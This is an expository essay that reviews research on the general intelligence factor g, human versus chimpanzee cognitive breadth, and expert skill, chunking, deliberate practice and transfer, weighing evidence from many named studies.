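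Kovacs and Conway report that simulated data from this model fit a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, although the model includes no general ability. Their 2019 paper *What Is IQ?* accordingly treats IQ as something that emerges from separate abilities. The theory also explains why test scores correlate more strongly among people of low ability. If most people fail a test because of its executive demands, their differences in verbal or spatial skill hardly affect their scores.

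Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from the neuroscientist John Duncan, who asked people to watch two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. They included nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average in fluid reasoning, and hardly anyone who scored above average.

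Direct measurements of executive processes support the theory less. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) used tasks that require people to suppress responses, switch between rules and discard outdated information. After general speed was separated out, these processes correlated with fluid reasoning at only about 0.02 to 0.22. General speed correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.17 to 0.36. Such tasks are known to be unreliable measures of individual differences, so the processes may matter more than these figures suggest, but the theory depends on a few executive processes that still need to be identified.

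### Brain damage and brain scans

If Thomson's bonds were scattered evenly through the brain, the effect of brain damage would depend on its amount but not its position. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared 80 patients with damage in different places. Damage to certain regions of the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and upper back of the brain, was associated with a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ for every 1 point associated with the same amount of damage elsewhere. This rules out an even scatter. Each region also contributed separately to the loss, which fits a theory of several limiting processes better than a theory of one. A defender of a single cause could still reply that a single capacity may depend on a network with several parts.

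Damage to the frontal lobes often severely impairs fluid reasoning while leaving vocabulary and general knowledge intact. A single cause of g could still explain this pattern, even though both kinds of test have high loadings on g. Patients learned their vocabulary before the injury, when that cause was still working, and they don't need to learn it again.

Scans of healthy people present a bigger difficulty for the idea that g is one thing in the brain. Johnson and colleagues found that general factors from three different test batteries correlated almost perfectly. If these factors measured one thing in the brain, researchers should find it in the same place whichever battery they used. But Richard Haier and colleagues reported in 2009 that the areas where grey matter volume correlates with g depend partly on the choice of tests. Fluid reasoning is more consistently located, mostly in the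 frontal and parietal lobes. Geary concentrates on it for that reason among others, and describes g as "potentially just a summary variable" for differences at several levels, from the connections between brain cells to the organisation of large networks. If so, two people could have similar scores on g for different biological reasons.

### Abilities measured over time

If the mutualism model is right, early test scores should predict later ones poorly, because the abilities have not yet had time to affect each other. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found that scores from the first three years of life had almost no correlation with scores at 18. But tests for babies consist of tasks like reaching for a cube, so they may measure something different from later tests.

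Gilles Gignac, a psychologist who has criticised mutualism, says that if the theory were right, the general factor would strengthen throughout childhood, but that it is already as strong at age 3 as it is later. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have replied that his main premise is mistaken. The factor's strength is hard to compare across ages because researchers can't give the same tests to a three-year-old and a teenager.

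A better test is to measure two abilities in the same people twice and see whether those who scored high on one at first gained more on the other. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues did this with vocabulary and matrix reasoning, which uses puzzles like Raven's. They retested 563 adolescents and young adults after about a year and a half. A high initial score on either test predicted a larger gain on the other, as mutualism requires.

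*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023) argues that this result may be a statistical artefact. The analysis compared people who had the same reasoning score at the start but different vocabularies. Those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their true reasoning ability, because the two abilities correlate. They will tend to score higher on the next reasoning test even if their reasoning hasn't improved.

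The effect can be substantial. Suppose the reasoning test has a reliability of 0.8 and correlates with vocabulary at 0.5, and nobody's real ability changes. People whose vocabulary is one standard deviation higher will still appear to gain an extra 0.13 standard deviations in reasoning.

Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, applied a similar method to 501 children tested three times between ages 7 and 13. They again found links in both directions, in children with and without a language disorder. The third round of testing helps, but the analysis still relates change to starting level, so the same criticism may apply.

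Not every pair of abilities shows this pattern. In *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills*, Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2022) studied infants in families with a history of autism. Language and hand control improved together, but a high level in one did not lead to faster growth in the other. Something else must have linked them, perhaps general maturation, and that could equally well link vocabulary and reasoning. An experiment that raised one ability and measured the change in the other would be stronger evidence than any of these studies.

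### Shared genes and the case for a causal g

Defenders of a causal g get their best evidence from genetic studies. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. *Beyond General Intelligence* (Stewart-Williams, 2025) puts the heritability of g at about 20% in infancy, 40% in childhood and 60% in adulthood. A genetic correlation measures how far the genes that affect one ability also affect another. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues estimated genetic correlations among seven cognitive tests, using DNA from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. One general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the tests, with a range of 9% to 95% across individual tests.

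A single cause would naturally explain the genetic correlations between tests, because genes that affected it would affect every test. But the other mechanisms also predict genetic correlations. If a gene in the mutualism simulation raises the ceiling for only one ability, solving the equation shows that every other ability also rises, by a sixth as much. Process overlap theory predicts genetic correlations too, if the genes for executive processes limit performance on many tests at once.

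The genetics of specific abilities don't fit any of the explanations neatly. Stewart-Williams describes a meta-analysis by Francesca Procopio and colleagues of 77 studies, with more than 747,000 twin comparisons covering 11 specific abilities. On average, these abilities were 56% heritable, and the part of them independent of g was 53% heritable. A large share of the genetic influence on mental abilities therefore doesn't pass through g. But unlike g, the specific abilities did not become more heritable with age. Mutualism has trouble explaining this, because if g is only the product of separate abilities, its heritability should not rise while theirs stays level.

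The strongest defense of g as a cause starts from the thermometers. The temperature of a gas is a summary that reflects the average energy of an enormous number of molecules, but we still say that it makes the mercury rise. By the same reasoning, the total of Thomson's bonds or the average of the ceilings in the mutualism model could cause test scores, even though each has many components. A cause also doesn't need a known mechanism. Breeders selected for milk yield long before anyone knew about DNA. On this view, critics have shown only that g is complicated. Their models were also built to reproduce a pattern that Spearman's simpler one had already predicted.

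Like temperature, g could be real without being one simple thing. We treat temperature as a cause because its effects don't depend on which molecules are moving fast. A radiator, an oven and a sunny window will all raise every thermometer in the room. If g is a cause in that sense, whatever raises it should raise scores on every test that loads on it, in proportion to the loadings.

### What schooling raises

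Schooling can help test explanations of the general factor because it raises intelligence scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The estimate depended on the research design. It was 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for an earlier intelligence score, 2.1 in studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer, and 5.2 in studies comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who were almost the same age but in different school years.

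They found gains in every broad kind of ability they examined. Schooling might have raised g, or it might have improved many separate skills. How the gains differ between tests is more informative than their average. If a year of school raised g by 0.2 standard deviations and did nothing else, then in the four-test example vocabulary should rise by 0.16, computation by 0.14, the block puzzle by 0.12 and digit span by 0.10.

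In 2015 Magnus Carlsson and colleagues used the Swedish army's tests of 18-year-old men to study how schooling affects test scores. The date of a man's test was close to random once the researchers allowed for his birthday and a few other facts, so some men had spent more days in school than others of the same age. Ten extra days of school raised scores on a synonyms test and a technical comprehension test by about 1% of a standard deviation, or nearly a fifth of a standard deviation over a school year. Scores on the logic and spatial tests did not rise, though a rise in g would have raised scores on all four tests.

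The result also counts against mutualism, though less strongly. Mutualism predicts that better vocabulary should eventually improve reasoning, but with links as strong as those in the simulation, a gain of 6 IQ points in one ability would raise each of the others by only about 1 point, and only after some time. A few weeks of extra school might be too little to show this effect.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied 1,091 people in Scotland whose intelligence was tested at age 11 and again, with ten varied tests, almost 60 years later at age 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted. The researchers compared models in which education affected only g, only particular tests, or both. The model with effects only on particular tests fit best.

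These people weren't randomly assigned to stay on at school, and a single test at 11 can't capture everything about a child's ability. Some of the apparent benefit of education probably arose because children who stayed on were already more able than their scores showed. That bias should have made the effect of education look more general than it was, because more able children tend to do better on every test.

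## Why humans can learn so many subjects

The general factor describes differences between people, not the gap between humans and chimpanzees in what they can learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, thinks this gap matters more for understanding general intelligence.

His argument starts with how little evolution prepared humans for most of what they learn. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans do neither by instinct, but they can study both and combine the ideas. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, adds that humans have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, although natural selection never favoured our ancestors for doing either.

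Humans outperform chimpanzees in a great many domains. A special adaptation might explain an advantage in one of them, but some, such as algebra and chess, are far too recent for natural selection to have produced a separate ability for each. Yudkowsky infers that the domains share underlying problems, and that human brains became better at solving those. Sailing a ship and forging a sword, for example, both involve correcting a movement while making it and breaking a long job into shorter ones, though the trades would have looked unrelated to an ancient Greek. A brain that improved at these two skills would be better at both trades, and at fighting with a spear as well.

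### Pigeons and flight

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to explain why he sets the general factor aside. Someone who wanted to build the first flying machine might well find a general factor of flying ability by measuring the speed and turning circle of many pigeons. The factor could reflect age, health or the state of the feathers. It would not explain how pigeons stay in the air, because it reflects only their differences and they all have wings. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) likewise treats g as a feature of a population rather than a measure of how general any one member is.

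The comparison is sound, but differences between individuals are still useful evidence. A pigeon with a broken wing can't fly, which is a good clue to what wings do, and studies of brain damage give similar clues about reasoning. Yudkowsky counts g as some evidence for a general ability, along with people like the mathematician John von Neumann, who excelled in several fields. But he thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

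### From a dull person to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people usually picture intelligence as a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He said the two would be almost side by side on a line that also included mice and chimpanzees.

Genetics gives a reason to think that people share the same complicated mental mechanisms, based on an argument by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Suppose a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would probably lack some of them. Natural selection can therefore build a complicated mechanism only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Einstein presumably had the same mental mechanisms as his neighbours, even if his worked better.

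Brain size differs much more between humans and chimpanzees than among most healthy human adults. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, while most healthy adults' brains are within about 20% of the human average.

Measuring distances on a line of intelligence requires a unit. An IQ score describes someone's position among other people, so it can't measure how far away a chimpanzee is. If the unit is discoveries in physics, the dull person and the chimpanzee are both at zero and Einstein is far above them. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for inherited mechanisms, but it doesn't follow that the gap in achievement between the dull person and Einstein is small.

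### Special-purpose modules

Most cognitive scientists agree that humans have some general advantage over chimpanzees in what they can learn, but they disagree about where it comes from. One tradition begins with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1983 that parts of the mind are modules, which work fast, automatically and without access to the rest of what a person knows. For example, in one well-known illusion, arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. Fodor thought that modules were mainly confined to perception and language, and that reasoning could draw on anything a person knows.

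Cosmides and Tooby went much further, proposing that reasoning also depends on many evolved mechanisms, each suited to a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or catching cheats. They argued that broad problems are difficult, so a mechanism with built-in knowledge of one kind of problem should do better than one that has to work everything out from nothing.

Their best-known evidence is a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether someone has broken a rule. If the rule is about letters and numbers, fewer than a quarter of people usually choose correctly. If the rule sets a condition for getting a benefit, such as being old enough to drink beer, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths choose correctly, although the logic is the same.

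Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, object that g also seems to be involved in detecting cheats, which they say counts strongly against a mind made of modules. The objection is weaker than it looks because, as the pigeon comparison shows, poor health or slow nerves could impair every module at once and so create a general factor in a mind made entirely of modules.

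Algebra is a bigger problem for the theory, because nobody could have evolved a module for it. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), Cosmides, Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker respond by crediting humans alone with "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect and so invent solutions to new problems. That is a reasonable addition, but it means that improvisational intelligence, rather than the specialised modules, explains why humans can learn new subjects.

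### More capacity for information

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that human intelligence required more information capacity but no new kind of mechanism. They define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They say humans have more of it because their cortex contains more neurons, and that the increase improved memory, learning and attention together.

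The theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at supposedly human skills, and many do. Chimpanzees usually fail to see relations between relations, such as that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, but those trained to use symbols for "same" and "different" can solve problems of this type. In a study of puzzle boxes, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution.

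It also predicts that a modest increase in capacity can produce what looks like a completely new ability. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an animal has an 80% chance of keeping each step of a procedure in mind, and a human has a 98% chance:

| Steps in the procedure | Animal completes it | Human completes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
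| 20 | 1% | 67% |

Someone who tested only the longest procedure would conclude that the animal lacked the ability altogether.

The theory's weakness is that one can explain almost any failure afterwards by claiming that the task needed too much information, so it needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on the tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest the number of neurons in the cortex, which predicts some abilities across species, such as self-control. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice as many as a human. Whales may have untested abilities, and they have no hands, but the number of neurons clearly isn't an adequate measure by itself.

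### Inherited knowledge

Boyd and colleagues, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, think both theories overstate what individual minds can do. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult habitat.

Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic. To survive the winter there, people needed five layers of footwear and parkas made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They also needed snow houses with a sunken entrance to keep heat in, soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, and a way to catch seals at their breathing holes. John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, with a large library and three years' food. Everyone died,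 although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make clothes, hunt seals and manage dogs, and survived.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had a crew of six. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but couldn't make them. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again, and the population grew. There is no reason to think that the Polar Inuit's intelligence fell and rose over this period, yet the range of things they could do shrank and then recovered. Much of human breadth must therefore come from what people learn from others.

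Culture can't be the whole explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that apes never reach the level of a human child, even when humans give them more direct teaching than children usually get. Humans must be born with something that lets them absorb so much. It could be a special talent for learning from other people, or a general capacity to learn from anything, including people.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

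In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two possibilities against each other by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but had not yet learned to read or started school.

Ten tasks were physical, such as following a treat hidden under one of several moving cups, choosing the larger amount of food and using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The researchers reasoned that the children should lead by the same margin on both kinds of task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans had a special gift for learning from others.

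| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% overall on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that appear early and let children learn everything else, which is a version of the cultural account.

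The tie on causality depends on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

About two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from the social learning task, which had only three trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning by watching relies heavily on memory, because the learner can't control the pace. If so, children could do better on that task because their memory is better in general, without having any special social ability.

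The participants' ages also matter, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. If general intelligence is mainly an ability to learn, its effects should build up over time, and a toddler who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee may already be learning much faster. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against a general advantage that shows up equally in every area from the start than against a general advantage in learning.

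### Disputes and later tests

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2019) challenges the fairness of comparisons between apes and children. The University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition* summarises the complaint that researchers compare apes raised in institutions with children raised in Western families, using Western gestures such as pointing. The University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths* adds that many of the apes are orphans, that they are usually much older than the children, and that the two groups hardly ever get exactly the same task in the same way.

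Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with people, and were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness can't explain the result. Upbringing still could, since a childhood full of people pointing at things would help more with the social tasks than with the moving cups.

Other species have since taken the same tests. Bonobos performed similarly to the other apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 13 macaques and 5 baboons did about as well as apes overall. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. This is a problem for the capacity theory, because a macaque's brain is less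 than a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's.

This may reflect the design of the tests more than the animals' abilities, though. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tasks were designed to detect human skills and could hide differences between other species. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study of 37 parrots that supports this warning. The birds often did no better than chance, although the same species had done well in earlier experiments, and they still matched chimpanzees on the social tasks. If an animal can match chimpanzees by guessing, the social tests are a poor way to compare chimpanzees with other animals.

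### General factors in other animals

Researchers have also looked for a general factor within single species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that when mice were tested on five learning tasks, the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. A first principal component would capture 20% even if the five tests were unrelated. If the mouse figures also come from principal components, the average correlation between tasks was only about 0.23 to 0.29, even though the percentages sound close to the human figure.

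Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, reversing a learned choice, remembering a picture and reacting quickly. Some of the correlations between tasks were negative, and it took two components to summarize the scores. When the researchers left out reaction time, every remaining task loaded positively on the first component. They had reason to distrust that task because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But a general factor that appears only after removing one of the four tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence.

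The pattern is less consistent in great apes. In *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, Herrmann and Call found one exceptional animal and some clusters of related abilities, but no general factor. For *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Manuel Bohn and colleagues tested 48 apes over a year and a half. Scores on non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another, but scores on social tasks did not correlate with one another or with the non-social scores.

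Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that factor methods can produce spurious results when researchers misapply them. They found a weak positive average of about 0.19 across 555 correlations from animal studies.

Comparisons between species show a stronger pattern. Fernandes and colleagues argue that primate species differ mainly on a general factor, so species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), a study of tamarin monkeys, cautions that such correlations could have spurious causes. An obvious one is shared ancestry. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas resemble one another in many ways because they descend from the same ancestor, so counting them as three separate cases exaggerates the evidence.

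### From many domains to one capacity

Comparing humans with chimpanzees raises a similar but more extreme problem, because it involves only two species. In Spearman's formula, two cases that differ on both measures always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Across humans and chimpanzees, skill at algebra correlates perfectly with skill at French, but also with hairlessness and walking upright. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, hands, length of childhood and much else, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences made humans able to learn so many subjects.

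The choice of domains also favours humans. People invented algebra, French and chess in forms that human minds can handle. If the list included remembering the locations of thousands of buried seeds, or finding the way home across hundreds of miles of unfamiliar country, some birds would beat us at those tasks. Humans would still have the greatest breadth on any sensible list, since most people could learn to navigate by satellite and no bird has. But how far we lead depends on which domains are listed, and *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality that would settle the question.

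Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the idea that humans evolved a separate ability for each subject. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so literacy must rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Humans learn far more subjects than they had time to evolve separate abilities for, so the same abilities must serve many subjects.

Yudkowsky leaves open how many such abilities there are. He describes an unknown number of new mental processes, improvements to old ones, and a bigger brain, which together made humans better at problems that many domains share. That description is consistent with either one capacity or a dozen.

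There is some evidence that human breadth requires both a large capacity to learn and a community with a great deal to teach. Only the first could be a single capacity inside one person's head. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs live among people and read their signals well, yet pick up very little of what people know, so this kind of social skill isn't enough. The Polar Inuit had fully human brains and still couldn't recreate a kayak that some of them had seen, so a powerful brain isn't enough either.

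## How expert skill is built and how far it transfers

A chess master can look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then put most of the pieces back on an empty board from memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found this in the 1940s while studying how masters think. Masters differed from weaker players more in their memory than in their thinking. They considered about as many moves, but they picked better moves to consider.

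### Chunks

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner on positions with 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games. After seeing a position for five seconds, the master correctly replaced about 16 pieces from memory, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master did worst, with about two pieces.

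The master's memory was therefore ordinary except when a position made sense. Chase and Simon explained this by chunking, which means grouping several items into one familiar unit. Short-term memory holds only a handful of units, but each unit can be large. In Stern's example, most people can't repeat the digits 91119893101990 after hearing them once. Someone who knows German history can hear them as two dates, 9 November 1989 (the fall of the Berlin Wall) and 3 October 1990 (reunification), and has only two things to remember.

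In chess, a chunk might be a castled king with the pawns in front of it. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces placed in quick succession usually defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same kind. Pieces separated by a pause of more than two seconds were related in these ways little more often than chance would predict, so Chase and Simon treated such pauses as the gaps between chunks. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4.

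Chase and Simon also predicted that the three players would recall the same number of chunks and differ only in chunk size, but the master recalled about eight chunks per position and the beginner about five. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have organised chunks into larger groups, or filled gaps by knowing where pieces usually stand.

Later work also corrected the result for random positions. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest from random boards in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is based on tournament results, recall about five more pieces from a real position but only about one more from a random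 one.

Chunking can explain this remaining advantage, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance and a master knows more patterns. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields, for example in musicians shown shuffled notes and programmers shown shuffled lines of code. The average correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after they adjusted for weak results that researchers may not have published.

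Chunks are very specific. Researchers usually estimate that a chess master knows about 50,000 of them, yet masters have more trouble recalling a real position when it is mirrored. Gobet and Simon describe a 1927 study in which leading masters took a varied set of psychological tests and did better than other people only on those that used chess material.

Memory for numbers can be just as specific. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He could repeat about seven digits at first and nearly 80 by the end. He was a keen runner and learned to group digits into running times, such as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds for a mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, he could repeat only about six.

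### Deliberate practice

Ericsson, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that practice explains most of the difference between experts and everyone else. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students in Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, the good students 5,300 and the future music teachers 3,400.

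Ericsson argued that expert skill comes from deliberate practice, not from just any experience, such as playing friendly games of chess for 20 years. Deliberate practice is designed to improve performance, as when a musician works on a difficult passage with feedback from a teacher. It takes effort and often isn't enjoyable.

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 157 results from studies of more than 11,000 people to find out how much of the variance in performance practice accounts for:

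| Domain | Variance that practice accounts for | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 |

Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reports that deliberate practice explains about 12% of the variation in performance overall, but the figure differs widely between domains. In games, practice correlates with performance at 0.51, which is as high as the old estimate for ability tests and job performance. That makes it one of the best predictors of skill that anyone has found. In professions such as insurance sales, it is hard even to say what counts as deliberate practice.

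Macnamara (2016) acknowledges in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* that part of the unexplained variance is measurement error. People don't remember accurately how much they practised ten years ago. If the measures of practice and of performance in games both had a reliability of 0.8, the 26% would rise to 0.26 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 41%. For practice to account for all the variance, both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.51.

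Ericsson's main objection was that the critics had counted the wrong activities. In a commentary on the later analysis of sports, Ericsson (2016) argued that 9 of its 52 results were not pure measures of practice. He also noted that it omitted two studies in which individual training led by a coach correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with whether athletes competed at international or only national level. Those figures come from small samples, and comparing two separate groups with nobody in between tends to inflate a correlation. But he was right that an hour of team training and an hour alone with a coach may have very different effects.

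In 2019 Ericsson and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the 2014 data using only the studies they thought had measured the right kind of practice. Practice accounted for 29% of the variance, or 61% after a large correction for measurement error, which still leaves more than a third to other factors. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, replied that Ericsson's definition had shifted. He sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes accepted practice that people designed themselves, including in studies that supported his view. The reply is persuasive, because a theory is hard to test if its author can decide afterwards which studies count.

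Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, with interviewers who didn't know which group each student belonged to. The weakest group had again practised least, with about 6,000 hours by age 20. But the good and the best students had each practised for about 11,000 hours, so practice didn't explain the difference between those two groups.

These correlations also can't show how much of the benefit comes from practice itself, since talented children may practise more because they enjoy it and get better teachers. In a 2014 study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins, Miriam Mosing and colleagues found that identical twins who had practised music more than their co-twins were no better at telling melodies, rhythms and pitches apart. The study tested only listening, however, and playing an instrument well still takes practice.

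### General ability and chess skill

If practice doesn't explain everything, general ability might explain some of the rest. Ericsson thought general ability matters for beginners but that experts get around its limits, much as the student who trained to recall digits got around the limits of short-term memory.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The correlations with chess skill were positive but modest:

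| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.24 |
| Acquired knowledge | 0.22 |
| Short-term and working memory | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| *The same tests grouped by content:* | |
| Numerical | 0.35 |
| Verbal | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. Spatial ability comes last even though chess players have to picture pieces moving around a board, perhaps because masters rely on remembered patterns instead. In a correction to the paper, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) lowered the average for the four broad abilities from 0.24 to 0.22. The results for acquired knowledge and processing speed were no longer statistically significant.

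In the original analysis, fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. This difference is consistent with Ericsson's view that experts need general ability less, but it could also result from range restriction, because ranked players differ less in skill than chess players in general. Range restriction can have the same effect in studies of people already hired for a job.

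If researchers know how much narrower the range is, they can calculate the effect:

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. Burgoyne and colleagues report that ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the Elo system as a whole, so u is 0.74. That would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to 0.24. Reducing it to 0.14 would require a u of about 0.42.

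On these figures, range restriction explains a little under half of the drop. The true share may be larger, because anyone with a rating has stuck with chess for longer than most people who learn the rules. Another complication is that nearly all the ranked players were measured by their ratings, while nearly all the unranked players, most of whom were children, were measured by a chess test. A child who is good at puzzles may do well on a test of chess puzzles without being very good at winning games.

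Selection can even turn a positive correlation negative. In 2007 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found that among elite young players in England, IQ and chess skill correlated at −0.51. The brighter children in this group had practised less. A child can get into an elite group through ability, practice or both, so children in the group with less of one tend to have more of the other.

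General ability doesn't always matter less as people become experts. In 2010, Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick tested how well 57 pianists could play music they had never seen before. Practice accounted for about 45% of the variance in performance and working memory for another 7%, with no sign that working memory mattered less among the pianists who had practised most. A sight-reader has to deal with new notes every second, whereas a chess player usually has time to think.

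### Near and far transfer

Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the academic selection argument*, found that chess players outscore non-players by about half a standard deviation on tests related to intelligence. Either chess makes people more intelligent, or intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

The first possibility requires transfer, which is improvement on one task because of practice on another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as repeating digits and repeating them backwards, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones, such as chess and arithmetic. Psychologists have been sceptical of far transfer since 1924, when Edward Thorndike tested more than 8,000 American high-school pupils twice, a year apart. At the time, schools taught Latin partly because they believed it trained the mind. Thorndike found that pupils' choice of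 subjects made little difference to how much their reasoning improved. Pupils who took Latin reasoned well mainly because they were already good at reasoning when they chose it.

Experiments can separate transfer from selection by giving some children chess lessons and others none. When Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 such studies in 2016, the chess groups scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher in mathematics, reading and other mental skills. But almost all of the studies compared chess with ordinary schooling alone. Any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may make children try harder on the next test. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, whose members do something equally new and interesting.

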